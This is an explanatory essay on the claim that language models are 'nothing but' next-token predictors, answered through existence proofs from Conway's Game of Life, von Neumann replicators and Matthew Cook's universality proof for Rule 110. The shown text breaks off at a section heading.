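# Cellular automata, ant colonies and the claim that AI is "nothing but" a simple process

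## What is the "nothing but" dismissal, and how do simple-rule systems answer it?

The "nothing but" dismissal is the inference from "this system only does simple operation X" to "this system cannot have ability Y". Many people apply it to language models, the neural networks that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on. Developers train these models to predict the next piece of a text. That description is roughly true, and people conclude from it that a program that only predicts text cannot reason, plan or be much of a danger to anyone.

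One answer to the "nothing but" dismissal is that systems far simpler than any neural network do things few people would guess from their parts. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, is a grid of squares that switch on and off by a rule that can be stated in two or three sentences. Rule 110 is simpler still, with a single row of cells that change according to an eight-line table. Ants in a colony respond mostly to whatever is near them. Whether these examples show anything about ChatGPT is a harder question, and the answer depends first on what the dismissal claims.

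Stephen Turner, at the University of Virginia, listed some versions that he kept meeting on social media in *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think* (2026): "fancy autocomplete", "just next-token prediction", "teaching sand to think". Often the phrase comes with reassurance attached. Borella (2026) calls AI "a sophisticated autocomplete engine" in a piece with the title "Why AI Will Not Take Over the World", though he also grants that the technology is impressive. Kelsey Piper explained why the claim matters in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*: if it were true, people could wave away warnings about AIs that act independently against human interests. (She thinks it is false.)

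In a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this habit "Justaism", after sentences like "GPT is justa next-token predictor". His list of examples ends with the supposed consequence, that AI takeover is "justa science-fiction fantasy". He argues that people confuse two questions. Whether AI will match humans at every task, or take over from them, is an empirical question, while whether it "truly thinks" is a philosophical one, and a person can consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second. So anyone who uses the dismissal as a reason not to worry must argue that there is something AI can't do, not only that it lacks some inner quality.

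### What a language model does

A language model takes in a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It does this with a great deal of arithmetic, mostly matrix multiplication, which is why people also dismiss AI as "just matrix multiplication". Training adjusts some of the numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, and a large model has billions of them.

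Training starts with random weights and a large amount of text. The sentence "Ants follow the trail" supplies three exercises: given "Ants", predict "follow"; given "Ants follow", predict "the"; given "Ants follow the", predict "trail". For each exercise, the training program computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. If "trail" got a probability of 0.25, the penalty is about 1.39; at 0.5, it is about 0.69. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the penalty and moves on to more text. To generate text, software picks a token using the network's predicted probabilities, adds it to the end of the list, and runs the network again on the extended list.

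The Wolfram Institute's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* describes the kind of predictor most people imagine when they hear "autocomplete". It searches billions of pages for the words "The best thing about AI is its ability to" and counts how often each word follows them. This fails for most prompts of any length because they appear on no page, so there is nothing to count. A trained network has to make a prediction even for those prompts. It also has to use the same weights for every prediction, which, as Mills argues, forces it to compress what the texts have in common. The term "next-token prediction" specifies the input, the output and the score, but not how the network gets from the input to the output.

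It is also often wrong to say that a model has only learned to predict the next token. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) point out that developers put most current models through further stages of training, with rewards based on human ratings or on rules that check the answer. They add that learning to predict the next token still took the vast majority of the data and computing power. The correction does little to persuade a determined sceptic, who can reply that the model still produces one token at a time, however it was trained.

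### The dismissal in three lines

Written out, the inference looks like this:

1. S only does X.
2. Nothing that only does X can do Y.
3. So S cannot do Y.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first two lines has to accept the third. Many critics of the dismissal accept the first line. *Memetic Judo #3*, a 2023 forum post, grants that language models are probabilistic pattern replicators and objects only that nothing about their intelligence follows. The dispute is mainly over line 2, which speakers usually leave unsaid.

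Line 2 is a universal claim about every system that only does X, including systems nobody has built, so a single verified exception refutes it. Such an exception is called an existence proof because it shows that something is possible. For example, a pocket calculator refutes the claim that nothing made only of on-off switches can add.

To count as an exception, though, a system must really do nothing except X, and it must really do Y. Agüera y Arcas (2025), in *What is Intelligence?*, comes close to saying that a language model qualifies. Nobody expected a next-word predictor to turn into "a real AI", he writes, but that is seemingly what happened with LaMDA, a giant model of 2021. A sceptic will reply that this is the very point in dispute. Systems outside the dispute are therefore appealing as examples, because everyone agrees on the rule and anyone can check the behavior.

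A cellular automaton doesn't predict tokens, so it cannot be a direct exception to the claim that "nothing that only predicts tokens can reason". It can refute the general belief that makes this claim sound obvious, that repeating a simple operation gives only simple results. Hussain and colleagues identify a version of this belief, the assumption that simple objectives "necessarily produce simple systems", and philosophers discuss a closely related mistake as the redescription fallacy. Someone may hold the claim about token prediction for a different reason, such as that text contains only the form of language and no amount of form adds up to meaning. Hussain and colleagues rightly set that argument aside as a serious one that deserves its own answer. They also complain that critics often fail to say which capacity they mean, and a claim that names no specific capacity can't be tested by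 looking for exceptions.

Refuting line 2 also leaves line 3 unproved, but line 3 could still be true, because the model may be unable to do Y for some other reason.

### Cellular automata and universal computers

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, that all update together by the same rule. The rule is local, meaning that a cell's next state depends only on its own current state and those of its near neighbors. The cells' starting states are either chosen by a designer or set at random. The mathematician John von Neumann was one of the inventors of cellular automata. According to a question-and-answer page from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute, the original aim was to build a physical model of computing and not only an abstract one, and one of von Neumann's questions was what a machine would need to copy itself.

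In the Game of Life (Life for short), each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbors. A live cell with two or three live neighbors stays alive. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive. Every other cell is dead at the next step. Here is one step worked by hand, starting from three live cells in a horizontal row on an otherwise empty grid.

| Cell | Now | Live neighbors | Next step |
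|---|---|---|---|
| Left end of the row | live | 1 | dead |
| Center of the row | live | 2 | live |
| Right end of the row | live | 1 | dead |
| Just above the center | dead | 3 | live |
| Just below the center | dead | 3 | live |

Every other cell is dead and has at most two live neighbors, so it stays dead. The row therefore turns into a column, and the next step turns it back. The same rule gives different results from other starting patterns. Two live cells side by side both die in the next step, since each has only one live neighbor. Four live cells in a square never change, since each has three.

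The rule alone doesn't determine what happens in Life. The game is deterministic, so the same starting pattern gives the same result every time, as the blog Do the Math notes. But the starting pattern matters as well as the rule. *LifeGPT* (2024), a paper on a transformer model for cellular automata, says that their behavior can be static, periodic, chaotic or complex, depending on both the rule and the initial condition. Saying that Life "only applies a rule about neighbors" therefore leaves out the effect of the starting pattern.

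Alan Turing's work provides a standard for how rich that behavior can get. In 1936 he described an imaginary machine with a strip of tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of instructions. A small table is enough to add one to a binary number. The head starts at the right-hand end. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves left; if it reads 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), the machine leaves 1100 (twelve). Turing also showed that a machine with one fixed table can imitate any other, as long as someone first writes a description of the other machine on the tape.

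A system is universal, or Turing-complete, if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given a suitable starting pattern and unlimited space and time. Life and Rule 110 are both universal, by proofs that come later. Chopra writes in *Emergent Complexity in 2D Cellular Automata* that structures on such a grid can compute anything a laptop can. That is correct under the conditions in the definition, but somebody has to find the suitable starting pattern, and the computation may be extremely slow. Universality also doesn't remove the limits that apply to all computers. For example, no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

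If some computer program can do Y, then a universal rule has a starting pattern that does Y too. The dismissal's claim that "nothing that only applies a simple local rule can do Y" is therefore false for every such Y. Universality doesn't help if Y is something that no program could have.

### How people make the reply

Most people who answer the dismissal in public don't seem to mention cellular automata. They talk about brains, atoms or evolution.

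Turner finds it accurate but useless to describe a human being as a collection of particles obeying physics. Chairs, memories and phones are real patterns at a higher level, with their own vocabulary and with rules compatible with the underlying physics. He takes this account of emergence from the physicist Sean Carroll, and the slogan "more is different" from a 1972 paper by Philip Anderson. On this view, calling a model "just next-token prediction" repeats the mistake of calling a person just atoms.

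This works as a reply to the inference, because a true description at the bottom level doesn't rule out abilities at a higher one. But people already know from ordinary life that humans, who are made of atoms, can think, and there is no comparable agreement about the model. Emergence also has to be shown case by case. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) uses a stricter test than Turner's, under which a system has emergent properties when a few summary variables can stand in for its detailed mechanism. The paper leaves open whether language models pass.

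In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that the dismissal confuses levels of optimization. Evolution shaped the human genome for survival and reproduction. The genome is too small to hold everything a person needs, so evolution produced brains that learn. According to predictive coding, an influential theory, they learn by constantly predicting the next piece of sensory input. The resulting person does a math problem by carrying the one, without thinking about reproduction or predicting anything. For AI, companies play the role of evolution, and next-token prediction is the learning method. The processes inside the finished network are a third level, which next-token prediction shaped but does not describe.

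Alexander admits that the popular version of the analogy, which puts reproduction in the place of token prediction, is slightly off because it compares an outer level with an inner one. His more exact version relies on predictive coding, a theory about brains that could turn out wrong. The essay's strongest evidence is a finding about an actual model. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, a literal next-token task. They found that the network represents the relevant counts as helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotation. This mechanism does not resemble a table of which token tends to follow which. Although the finding shows that the mechanism can be elaborate, it covers one narrow task and does not show that the model reasons.

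Hussain and colleagues answer the dismissal by joking that the same logic makes humans "just next-child producers", though they concede that evolution may have had a richer environment to work with than a pile of online text. The blogger Domenic, answering Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG, says that models "just" predict text in the sense that physics "just" predicts the next state of the universe. *Memetic Judo #3* argues that the brain is a physical system, that mathematical functions can approximate physical systems, and that large enough neural networks can approximate any function, so some network could be generally intelligent. Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training on text finds them.

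The same author notes that none of the replies based on brains will persuade a reader who doubts that the brain is merely physical, since such a reader can always say that neurons are not the whole story. Nobody can make the same objection to Life, because its complete rule fits in a short paragraph and readers can see that it has no extra ingredient. This is the best reason to prefer a cellular automaton as the counterexample, yet surprisingly few people use one.

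Some people answer the dismissal by pointing to simple-rule systems such as Conway's Game of Life. The philosopher Daniel Dennett is the clearest named example, although he was answering the older claim that computers cannot think. According to Mind Matters' *Can a Game Prove That Computers Could Really Think?* (2018), he liked Life partly because he thought it could help people understand how computers could be genuinely intelligent. In a Hacker News thread on language models, *Why do LLMs have emergent properties?*, the user atoav calls Life the go-to example of complex behavior from simple rules. Forum commenters also draw a looser parallel with Turing machines, which have simple inner workings but can compute things that look nothing like them.

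The Mind Matters article itself takes the opposite view. Its author accepts that Life's simple rules give rise to great diversity, but concludes that the game makes it "manifestly obvious" that conventional computers could never be intelligent in the strong sense. Two people can agree on every cell of the grid and still disagree about what it shows, because one of them has in mind a Y that no amount of correct computation would supply.

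Two questions remain. The first is what Life, Rule 110 and ant colonies have been shown to do, and how much of that is due to the rule rather than to whoever arranged the starting pattern. The second is whether any of these results apply to a given language model, whose weights came from training rather than from a designer who knew what the model was supposed to compute.

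## What has been built in Conway's Game of Life?

In the 1940s von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. There are two apparent obstacles. Factories are more complicated than what they make, and a machine that copied itself would seem to need a full plan of itself inside it, which would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on forever.

Von Neumann's answer was a machine on a grid in which each cell has one of 29 states. The machine has a constructor, a copier and a long tape of instructions. The constructor follows the instructions to build another constructor and copier. The copier then duplicates the tape symbol by symbol, without carrying out the instructions, and attaches the duplicate to the new machine. The tape therefore doesn't have to describe itself, which avoids the endless series of plans.

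Cellular automata began as an existence proof, or at least as a plan for one, since von Neumann worked without a computer and never ran the machine. *Fully self-directed replication* (Goucher, 2018) surveys the self-copying machines that people have designed since. Several of them, in von Neumann's rule or close variants of it, have completed at least one full cycle of copying in simulation, but others have not. In 1968 the computer scientist Edgar Codd designed a self-copying computer that needed only eight states per cell. Tim Hutton built it with slight corrections in 2010, but nobody has seen it finish a copy, which by one estimate would take 1,000 years.

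Claims about Life should be sorted in the same way, by whether someone has argued that a pattern must exist, written it out cell by cell, or run it to the end.

Life's advantage over these older automata is its much smaller rule. Goucher measures a rule by the number of bits it takes to write it out. A cell in Life is live or dead and has between zero and eight live neighbors, so the rule covers 18 cases and needs one bit for each. Codd's rule takes 25,056 bits, and a 32-state version of von Neumann's takes about 168 million. A sceptic can fairly complain that von Neumann put much of the machinery into the rule, but Life's 18 bits leave little room for that.

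### Gliders and the glider gun

The row of three live cells worked through earlier is the blinker, and it stays where it is. Under the same rule (birth on three live neighbors, survival on two or three), five live cells in another arrangement make a glider, shown here with # for live and a dot for dead:

```
gen 0      gen 1      gen 2      gen 3      gen 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
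. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

From generation 0 to generation 1, the glider's top and bottom left cells die because each has only one live neighbor. The other three live cells survive because they have two or three. Two dead cells, one at the left end of the second row and one below the middle of the third, come alive because each has exactly three live neighbors. By generation 4 the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right. No cell has moved, and the rule contains nothing about moving objects. Richard Guy spotted the glider, which nobody had designed, in 1969 while Conway's group was tracking how a different small pattern evolved.

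Conway conjectured that no pattern could grow forever, though he later said he had hoped someone would prove him wrong. Martin Gardner introduced Life to the public in *Scientific American* in October 1970. *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life* (Rendell, 2014) reports that in November Bill Gosper found a pattern that grows without limit, the glider gun, and won a $50 prize for it.

The gun depends on a small pattern called the queen bee. *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* (Brown, Karpovich and colleagues, 2023) describes its behavior. After 15 generations a queen bee reappears facing the other way and leaves behind a stationary clump of cells called a beehive. After another 15 it is back where it started, but it runs into the beehive and the cycle breaks down. Gosper found that two queen bees, placed correctly, clear away each other's debris. In one arrangement, each encounter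 leaves a glider. The gun therefore returns to its original state every 30 generations while another glider flies off, and the number of live cells keeps rising.

Gosper chose where to put the two queen bees, and the rest follows from the rule. His gun is also an existence proof, which anyone with a computer can check in seconds.

### How gliders can compute

A gun sends out one glider every 30 generations. To send a message, a designer removes some of the gliders, so that each remaining glider stands for 1 and each missing one for 0.

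Logic gates can be built from glider collisions, because two gliders that meet at a right angle with the correct timing destroy each other. A NOT gate sends a full stream from a gun, with a glider in every slot, across an input stream A. Each glider in A destroys one from the gun and each gap lets one through, so the gun's stream comes out as the inverse of A.

If the same gun stream then goes on to cross a second input B, the crossing gives an AND gate. Here are the four possible combinations, one per slot:

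```
input A                              1 1 0 0
input B                              1 0 1 0
gun stream after crossing A          0 0 1 1    NOT A
B after the gun stream crosses it    1 0 0 0    A AND B
gun stream after crossing both       0 0 0 1    neither A nor B
```

A glider in B survives only if A has used up the gun's glider in that slot, so B's output is 1 only where both inputs were 1. Reversing the last line with another NOT gate gives OR. Every logic circuit in an ordinary computer can be built from these gates.

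Building these circuits still poses many practical problems. Two streams with a glider every 30 generations can't cross without hitting each other, so designers thin them to one glider every 60. They do this with a "kickback" collision, in which one glider sends another back the way it came. Signals also have to reach each gate at exactly the right generation, and a delay in one part of the circuit can disrupt everything after it.

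A universal computer also needs unlimited memory, which Conway provided by storing each number as a distance. A block, the square of four live cells that never changes, sits on a diagonal, and a volley of gliders can push it further out or pull it back. The number is the block's distance from its base position. Because the grid is infinite, a finite machine can store a number of any size.

Two such numbers can represent the tape of a Turing machine. The symbols to the left of the head form one binary number and the symbols to the right form another, with the lowest digit nearest the head in both. For example, the left side might be 101 (five) and the right side, reading outward from the head, 0, 1, 1 (six). If the machine writes a 1 and moves right, the left number doubles and gains the new symbol, becoming 2 × 5 + 1 = 11, or 1011 in binary. The right number halves to three, and the remainder,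 0, is the symbol now under the head. This requires only adding, doubling and halving, which a few counters with a short program can do.

Conway set out this argument in 1982 in *Winning Ways*, which he wrote with Elwyn Berlekamp and Richard Guy. Rendell calls it a proof of universality, while Brown and colleagues describe the early arguments as not constructive. These descriptions are mostly compatible, because Conway listed the parts and showed that they were sufficient, but nobody had a complete pattern to run.

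In the mid-1980s David Buckingham and Mark Niemiec built a circuit that adds two binary numbers of any length, sent lowest digit first. In Rendell's example, it adds 14 and 3 in 900 generations. Conway's memory design needed 30 gliders to change the stored number by one, but a version that Dean Hickerson built in 1990 needed three to change it in one direction and two in the other.

### Turing machines made of live cells

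Paul Rendell finished the first explicit Turing machine in Life in 2000. It has three internal states and three symbols, and all it does is double a string of 1s. The pattern has 36,500 live cells in an area of 1,700 by 1,600 cells. Given the string 11, it produces 1111 after 15 steps, which take 165,600 generations of Life.

Nine memory cells hold the machine's instruction table, one for each combination of state and symbol. Rendell's *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* describes each memory cell as a loop with room for eight gliders, which go round every 240 generations. The gaps between the gliders encode the instruction. To look up an instruction, the machine sends one moving pattern along the row for the current state and another along the column for the current symbol. They collide at the right memory cell, releasing a glider that opens a gate and lets a copy of the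 instruction out. The tape consists of two stacks of trapped gliders, one on each side of the head. To move the head, the machine takes a symbol from one stack and adds one to the other.

Chapman built a universal machine in 2002 from Conway's sliding-block counters. It has about 240,000 live cells and needs more than 32 million generations to compute 1 + 1, but its slowness doesn't affect the proof of universality.

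In 2010 Rendell made his own machine universal by enlarging it to 13 states and eight symbols, enough to read a description of another Turing machine from the tape and imitate it. This version covers about 12,700 by 12,700 cells and took about 116 million generations to imitate the string doubler. Its tape still had a fixed length, so it could run out of memory. In 2011 he added two convoys of moving patterns that build new tape at both ends faster than the machine can use it. LifeWiki's *Fully universal Turing machine* lists the resulting pattern at 692,013 live cells in a square about 81,000 cells on a side.

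People have built and run these computers, so no one has to take Life's universality on trust. But they required a great deal of human design. Rendell used parts that other enthusiasts had found over 30 years. He wrote scripts to fit them together with the right timing, designed the self-extending tape by working backward from a finished tape cell to empty space, and wrote the instruction table. Gliders and their collisions arise from Life's rule without anyone planning them, but people decided what they would compute.

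### Patterns that build patterns

Colliding gliders can also leave something behind, such as a block, and a careful sequence of collisions can assemble larger objects. *Winning Ways* shows 13 gliders that together make a glider gun. A pattern that can aim gliders can therefore build guns, and a computer in Life consists mostly of guns. Conway used this in 1982 to argue that self-copying patterns must exist. Ghassaei (2020) knew the argument from William Poundstone's book *The Recursive Universe*. Nobody has built Conway's own blueprint, and it appears in Goucher's comparison only as a rough hypothetical design.

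Between December 2009 and May 2010, Andrew Wade built Gemini, the first pattern to make a complete copy of its own machinery. It has two identical halves, far apart, with a long tape of gliders shuttling between them. Each half has three construction arms, which build things at a distance by sending out gliders. When the tape arrives, its gliders direct the arms to build a new half a little further along and destroy the old one. According to LifeWiki's *Gemini*, the pattern has 846,278 live cells and, after 33,699,586 generations, has moved 5,120 cells along one axis and 1,024 along the other. In *Geminoid Research* (2010), Dave Greene, another Life builder, compared the feat to making a jet airplane out of Model T parts. Gemini was the largest known moving pattern by diameter until Annelid overtook it in 2026.

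Gemini destroys the parent each time it builds a copy, so there is never more than one of it, and it reuses its tape instead of copying it. Von Neumann's scheme called for both a new machine and a new tape, so the Physics Today headline *Gamer creates self-replicating mathematical organism* (2010), typical of the admiring press coverage, was generous. In 2013 Greene built a pattern that does copy its own tape, but Goucher still doesn't count it as a replicator in the strictest sense, because the number of copies able to reproduce never grows.

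Stephen Wolfram, a physicist known for his work on simple automata, had a different objection. Boing Boing's *First self-replicating mathematical creature* (2010) reports that he considered the whole approach overkill. Rule 90, an automaton with a single row of cells, copies any starting pattern at all. In Rule 90 a cell is live at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbors is live now, and four steps are enough to double this one:

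```
step 0    . . . . # # . # . . . .
step 4    # # . # . . . . # # . #
```

Wolfram is right that copying by itself is easy to achieve. But Rule 90 copies every pattern, so the pattern contributes nothing to the process. Goucher makes this point about a similar rule by Edward Fredkin, in which even a photograph of Fredkin would replicate. Life's rule doesn't copy every pattern. A pattern in Life that copies itself does so because of how somebody arranged it, which makes Life a better test of von Neumann's question than Rule 90.

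Goucher announced his own machine, the 0E0P metacell, in November 2018 as the first pattern in Life whose copies can go on multiplying without limit. Each metacell behaves like a single giant cell of another automaton. It receives a number from each of its four neighboring places, which is from 1 to 7 if the place is occupied and 0 if it is empty. It combines the four numbers into an index, 8³*a* + 8²*b* + 8*c* + *d*, and looks up that entry in a table of 4,096 entries. For example, the inputs 3, 0, 0 and 1 give the index 3 × 512 + 1 = 1,537. If the entry is 0, the metacell destroys itself. Otherwise, it builds a copy of itself in every empty neighboring place, passes the number on to its neighbors, and then destroys itself to make room.

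What the metacells do as a group depends on how the table is filled in. Depending on the table, they can multiply like the simple copying loops of other automata or imitate any automaton of the same general type as Life, including Life itself. Earlier metacells could do some of this, but only on a grid already full of them. An "off" 0E0P cell is empty space, hence the name. Goucher ran the machine and published a video in which each frame took an hour of computing. In the forum thread *Sample metapatterns made of Calcyman's metacells*, he had predicted a cycle of 2³⁴ generations if he was lucky and 2³⁶ if not, or roughly 17 or 69 billion. He had already finished the timing and logic circuits but still expected a few more months of work.

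The metacell shows that a system can copy itself even if its basic rule doesn't provide for copying. It doesn't show that self-copying patterns are common in Life or that they would arise by chance. *Winning Ways* suggests that a large enough random grid would contain some, but this argument rests only on the grid's size, and no one has observed such a case. Life also has patterns that no machine in it can build. Esolang's *Game of Life* describes one, found in 2022, that fits in a box of 60 by 53 cells and can only come from an earlier state that already contains it.

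### Oscillators of every period

An oscillator is a pattern that returns to its starting state after a fixed number of generations, called its period. The blinker has period 2. People had wondered since the early days of Life whether there is an oscillator with every whole-number period, and in 2023 Brown and colleagues showed that there is.

For long periods the proof is short. It uses the Snark, an arrangement of stationary clumps that turns a glider by 90 degrees and then repairs itself. Put four Snarks at the corners of a tilted rectangle and a glider will circulate forever. If the rectangle measures *n* by *m* diagonal steps, the glider travels 2*n* + 2*m* steps at four generations each, and each Snark delays it by two generations, so one lap takes

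4(2*n* + 2*m*) + 8 = 8(*n* + *m* + 1) generations.

With eight evenly spaced gliders on the track, the whole pattern repeats every *n* + *m* + 1 generations, when each glider reaches the place of the next one. The period is 43 when *n* = *m* = 21, and larger rectangles give every period above that. Below 43 the method fails because the next glider arrives before the Snark has recovered.

Life enthusiasts knew that a reflector like the Snark had to exist long before anyone found the Snark. In the early argument, an incoming glider sets off a chain of collisions that builds an entire computer with a construction arm. The computer fires one glider at a right angle, rebuilds the original objects and destroys itself. This argument showed that at most finitely many oscillator periods could be missing, but it did not produce a usable reflector. Mike Playle found the Snark in 2013 with a search program.

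Oscillators with periods below 43 had to be found one period at a time. Twelve periods were still missing at the turn of the millennium, including 43 itself and a few above it, and the last two, 19 and 41, were found in 2023. Random starting patterns helped only a little because they mostly settle into blinkers and other common debris. One project has run more than 450 trillion of them and found a few rare oscillators. In *What Can We Learn about Engineering & Innovation from Half a Century*, Wolfram distinguishes inventing something from known parts from discovering it by automatic search. Finding the oscillators took both, since programs found the ones with periods 19 and 41, but people had written those programs around ideas about which small patterns were likely to recur. Luka Okanishi completed the period-23 oscillator by hand in 2019 from another hobbyist's near miss.

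The result is a proof, and every oscillator it relies on is an explicit pattern that anyone can run. It took more than 50 years, although the rule was public the whole time. For period 38, Jason Summers had the active part in 2000, but only as a piece of an endlessly repeating pattern. It didn't work on its own until 2022, when David Raucci used a stabilizing piece that another hobbyist had discovered.

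## How does Rule 110 compute, and how much of the work is done by the starting pattern?

The computers that people have built in Life use a two-dimensional grid, where signals can turn corners and go around obstacles. Rule 110 has only a single row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next state depends on its own state and on those of its left and right neighbors. Three cells can take eight combinations of states, so eight entries specify the whole rule:

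```
left, center, right    111  110  101  100  011  010  001  000
new center              0    1    1    0    1    1    1    0
```

The name comes from the bottom line, since 01101110 is 110 in binary (64 + 32 + 8 + 4 + 2). There are 256 ways to fill in that line, each numbered the same way. Rule 90, the automaton that copies every pattern, is another.

Matthew Cook, who proved that Rule 110 is universal, gives a shorter version of the rule in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009). A 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbor is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbors are 1, and all other cells stay as they are. Here are seven steps from a single 1 with nothing but 0s around it:

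```
step 0    0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
step 1    0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1
step 2    0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1
step 3    0 0 0 0 1 1 0 1
step 4    0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1
step 5    0 0 1 1 0 0 0 1
step 6    0 1 1 1 0 0 1 1
step 7    1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1
```

At step 3, for example, the middle of the three 1s turns to 0 because it has a 1 on each side. The pattern grows only to the left because a 0 changes only when it has a 1 on its right.

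After a random start, most of the row settles into a repeating background of 14 cells, 11111000100110, with small disturbances moving through it. Applying the rule once gives the same background again, four cells further left. The disturbances are gliders, as in Life. The simplest consists of six extra cells inserted into the background, shown here in brackets:

```
time 0    11111000100110[111110]11111000100110
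time 3    1011111000100110[111110]111110001001
```

After three steps, the glider has moved two cells right and the background on both sides is intact. *A Computation in a Cellular Automaton Collider Rule 110* (Martínez, Adamatzky and McIntosh, 2016) lists 14 kinds of glider, some moving left, some right and some stationary. Gliders on a single row can't go around each other, so a computer made of them has to work even though its signals constantly collide.

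### From a Turing machine to a cyclic tag system

Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 is universal. Cook, then his assistant, worked out a proof in 1994 and published it in 2004 in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. The proof uses a chain of systems, each simulating the one before it, with Rule 110 last.

The first link is a tag system, which consists of a string of letters and one rule for each letter. At every step it removes a fixed number of letters from the front of the string. It then adds new letters to the back, and only the first of the removed letters determines which ones. The following example, by Liesbeth De Mol, removes two letters at a time:

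A → BC, B → A, C → AAA

Starting from AAA, the system produces ABC, CBC, CAAA and AAAAA, so three As have become five. In general, it halves an even number of As and turns an odd number *x* into (3*x* + 1)/2. Nobody has proved that repeating this operation always reaches 1, so even three rules of this kind can pose an unsolved problem.

To imitate a Turing machine, Cook first turns the symbols on each side of the head into a number, as Conway did in Life. The tag system writes these numbers as tallies, so eleven is a run of eleven Ls. If the system removes two letters at a time, the rule L → L halves a run and L → LLLL doubles it. When a run has an odd length, the next pass over the string starts one letter off, and this offset indicates which symbol is under the head.

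Cook invented a simpler kind of system, the cyclic tag system, for the next link. It has a tape of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of strings. At every step it deletes the first symbol on the tape. If that symbol was a 1, it adds the current string to the end of the tape. If it was a 0, it adds nothing. Either way, it then moves to the next string in the list, returning to the top after the last one.

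De Mol's tag system can take this form too. A, B and C become 100, 010 and 001. The list contains the translations of BC, A and AAA, followed by three empty strings. Six steps then do the work of one step of the tag system:

```
step   string from list   symbol deleted   tape afterwards
start                                      100100100        (AAA)
1      010001             1                00100100010001
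2      100                0                0100100010001
3      100100100          0                100100010001
4      (empty)            1                00100010001
5      (empty)            0                0100010001
6      (empty)            0                100010001        (ABC)
```

The 1 in a letter's code is read exactly when the list reaches that letter's replacement. The three empty strings ensure that the second letter in each pair adds nothing, since the tag system removes that letter without reading it.

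### How gliders carry out the steps

In Rule 110 the tape stays in the middle of the row, the list comes in from the right, and a kind of clock comes in from the left. Cook builds these parts mainly from three kinds of glider.

| Glider | Movement | Use |
|---|---|---|
| C₂ | none | symbols on the tape |
| Ē | eight cells left every 30 steps | the list, and new symbols on their way to the tape |
| A | two cells right every three steps | the clock |

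Each symbol on the tape is a group of four C₂ gliders, and only the spacing distinguishes a 1 from a 0. In the units that Martínez and colleagues use, the gaps are 9, 9 and 7 for a 1 and 9, 5 and 7 for a 0. Each symbol in the list is a train of 12 Ē gliders, which are also spaced differently for a 0 and a 1. Another group of gliders, called the leader, precedes each string in the list.

A step begins when a leader hits the nearest symbol on the tape and destroys it, which sends a signal right, toward the string that follows the leader. If the destroyed symbol was a 0, the signal erases the whole string. If it was a 1, the signal converts the string into a lighter form that can pass through the remaining tape without changing it. At the far end of the tape, the clock gliders turn the converted symbols into stationary C₂ gliders. The tape has then lost a symbol at one end and gained a string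 at the other, as the cyclic tag system requires.

All of this depends on exact spacing. Whether an Ē glider passes through the clock gliders or becomes part of the tape depends only on the distance between them, modulo 6. Cook's design of February 1994 failed because one of the equations for these distances always had an odd number on one side and an even number on the other. He found and fixed the problem within weeks. The final version still needs the length of every string in the list to be divisible by six, so some lists require padding.

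Cook's 2009 paper turns the proof into a compiler, a procedure that converts any Turing machine and its tape into a starting pattern for Rule 110. The compiler uses 12 ready-made blocks of cells that fit together along zigzag edges. For the tape 0010, it places the blocks C, E, D, E, D, F, D, E and G, where E stands for 0 and F for 1. It builds the list on the right in the same way. Then it calculates how far apart the clock gliders must be so that none arrives too early, and repeats the patterns on both sides forever.

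Rule 110 never stops, so the construction needs another way to show that the Turing machine has stopped. Once the machine stops, the list adds nothing more to the tape, and eventually some clock gliders hit a leftover symbol. This collision produces the sequence 01101001101000, which has not appeared in the row before. No program can decide for every Turing machine whether it will stop, so no program can decide for every starting pattern whether that sequence will ever appear.

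Martínez and colleagues ran a small example, a cyclic tag system whose list contains just 11 and 10. Working by hand from the tape 1 gives the successive tapes 11, 110, 1011, 01110, 1110 and 11010. The Rule 110 version used a row of 56,240 cells and took 57,400 steps to write 1110111, the first seven bits that the system adds to its tape. Cook's simulations also ran without problems, but simulations can't prove a claim about every Turing machine, so the proof relies on checking each type of collision. Richard (2008) later gave another complete proof that treats the collisions more formally.

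### The cost in time

Tallies store large numbers inefficiently. Twenty binary symbols on one side of the head can represent a number as large as 1,048,575. For a number that size, the tag system has to work through about a million letters for each step of the Turing machine, and each additional symbol on the tape doubles that. The first version of the construction therefore took exponential time.

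The tag system cannot simply switch to ordinary digits, because a digit's value depends on its position and the system keeps no record of which letters stood next to which as it works through the string. Cook calls this the geometry problem.

Neary and Woods (2006) showed in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that Rule 110 can simulate a Turing machine in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the original computation. In Cook's version of their method, the string acts as a loop and the head only moves right, so the system only has to find the next symbol after the head. It crosses out every second candidate, then every second one of those that remain, until one is left. Eight candidates take three rounds and a million take about 20. The system also keeps a run of letters whose length is a power of two and halves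 it in every round. The length is odd only when it reaches one, which is the signal to stop.

This speed-up weakens the complaint that Rule 110's ability to compute is only a technicality, but the construction is still far too slow to be practical.

### Does the encoding do the computing?

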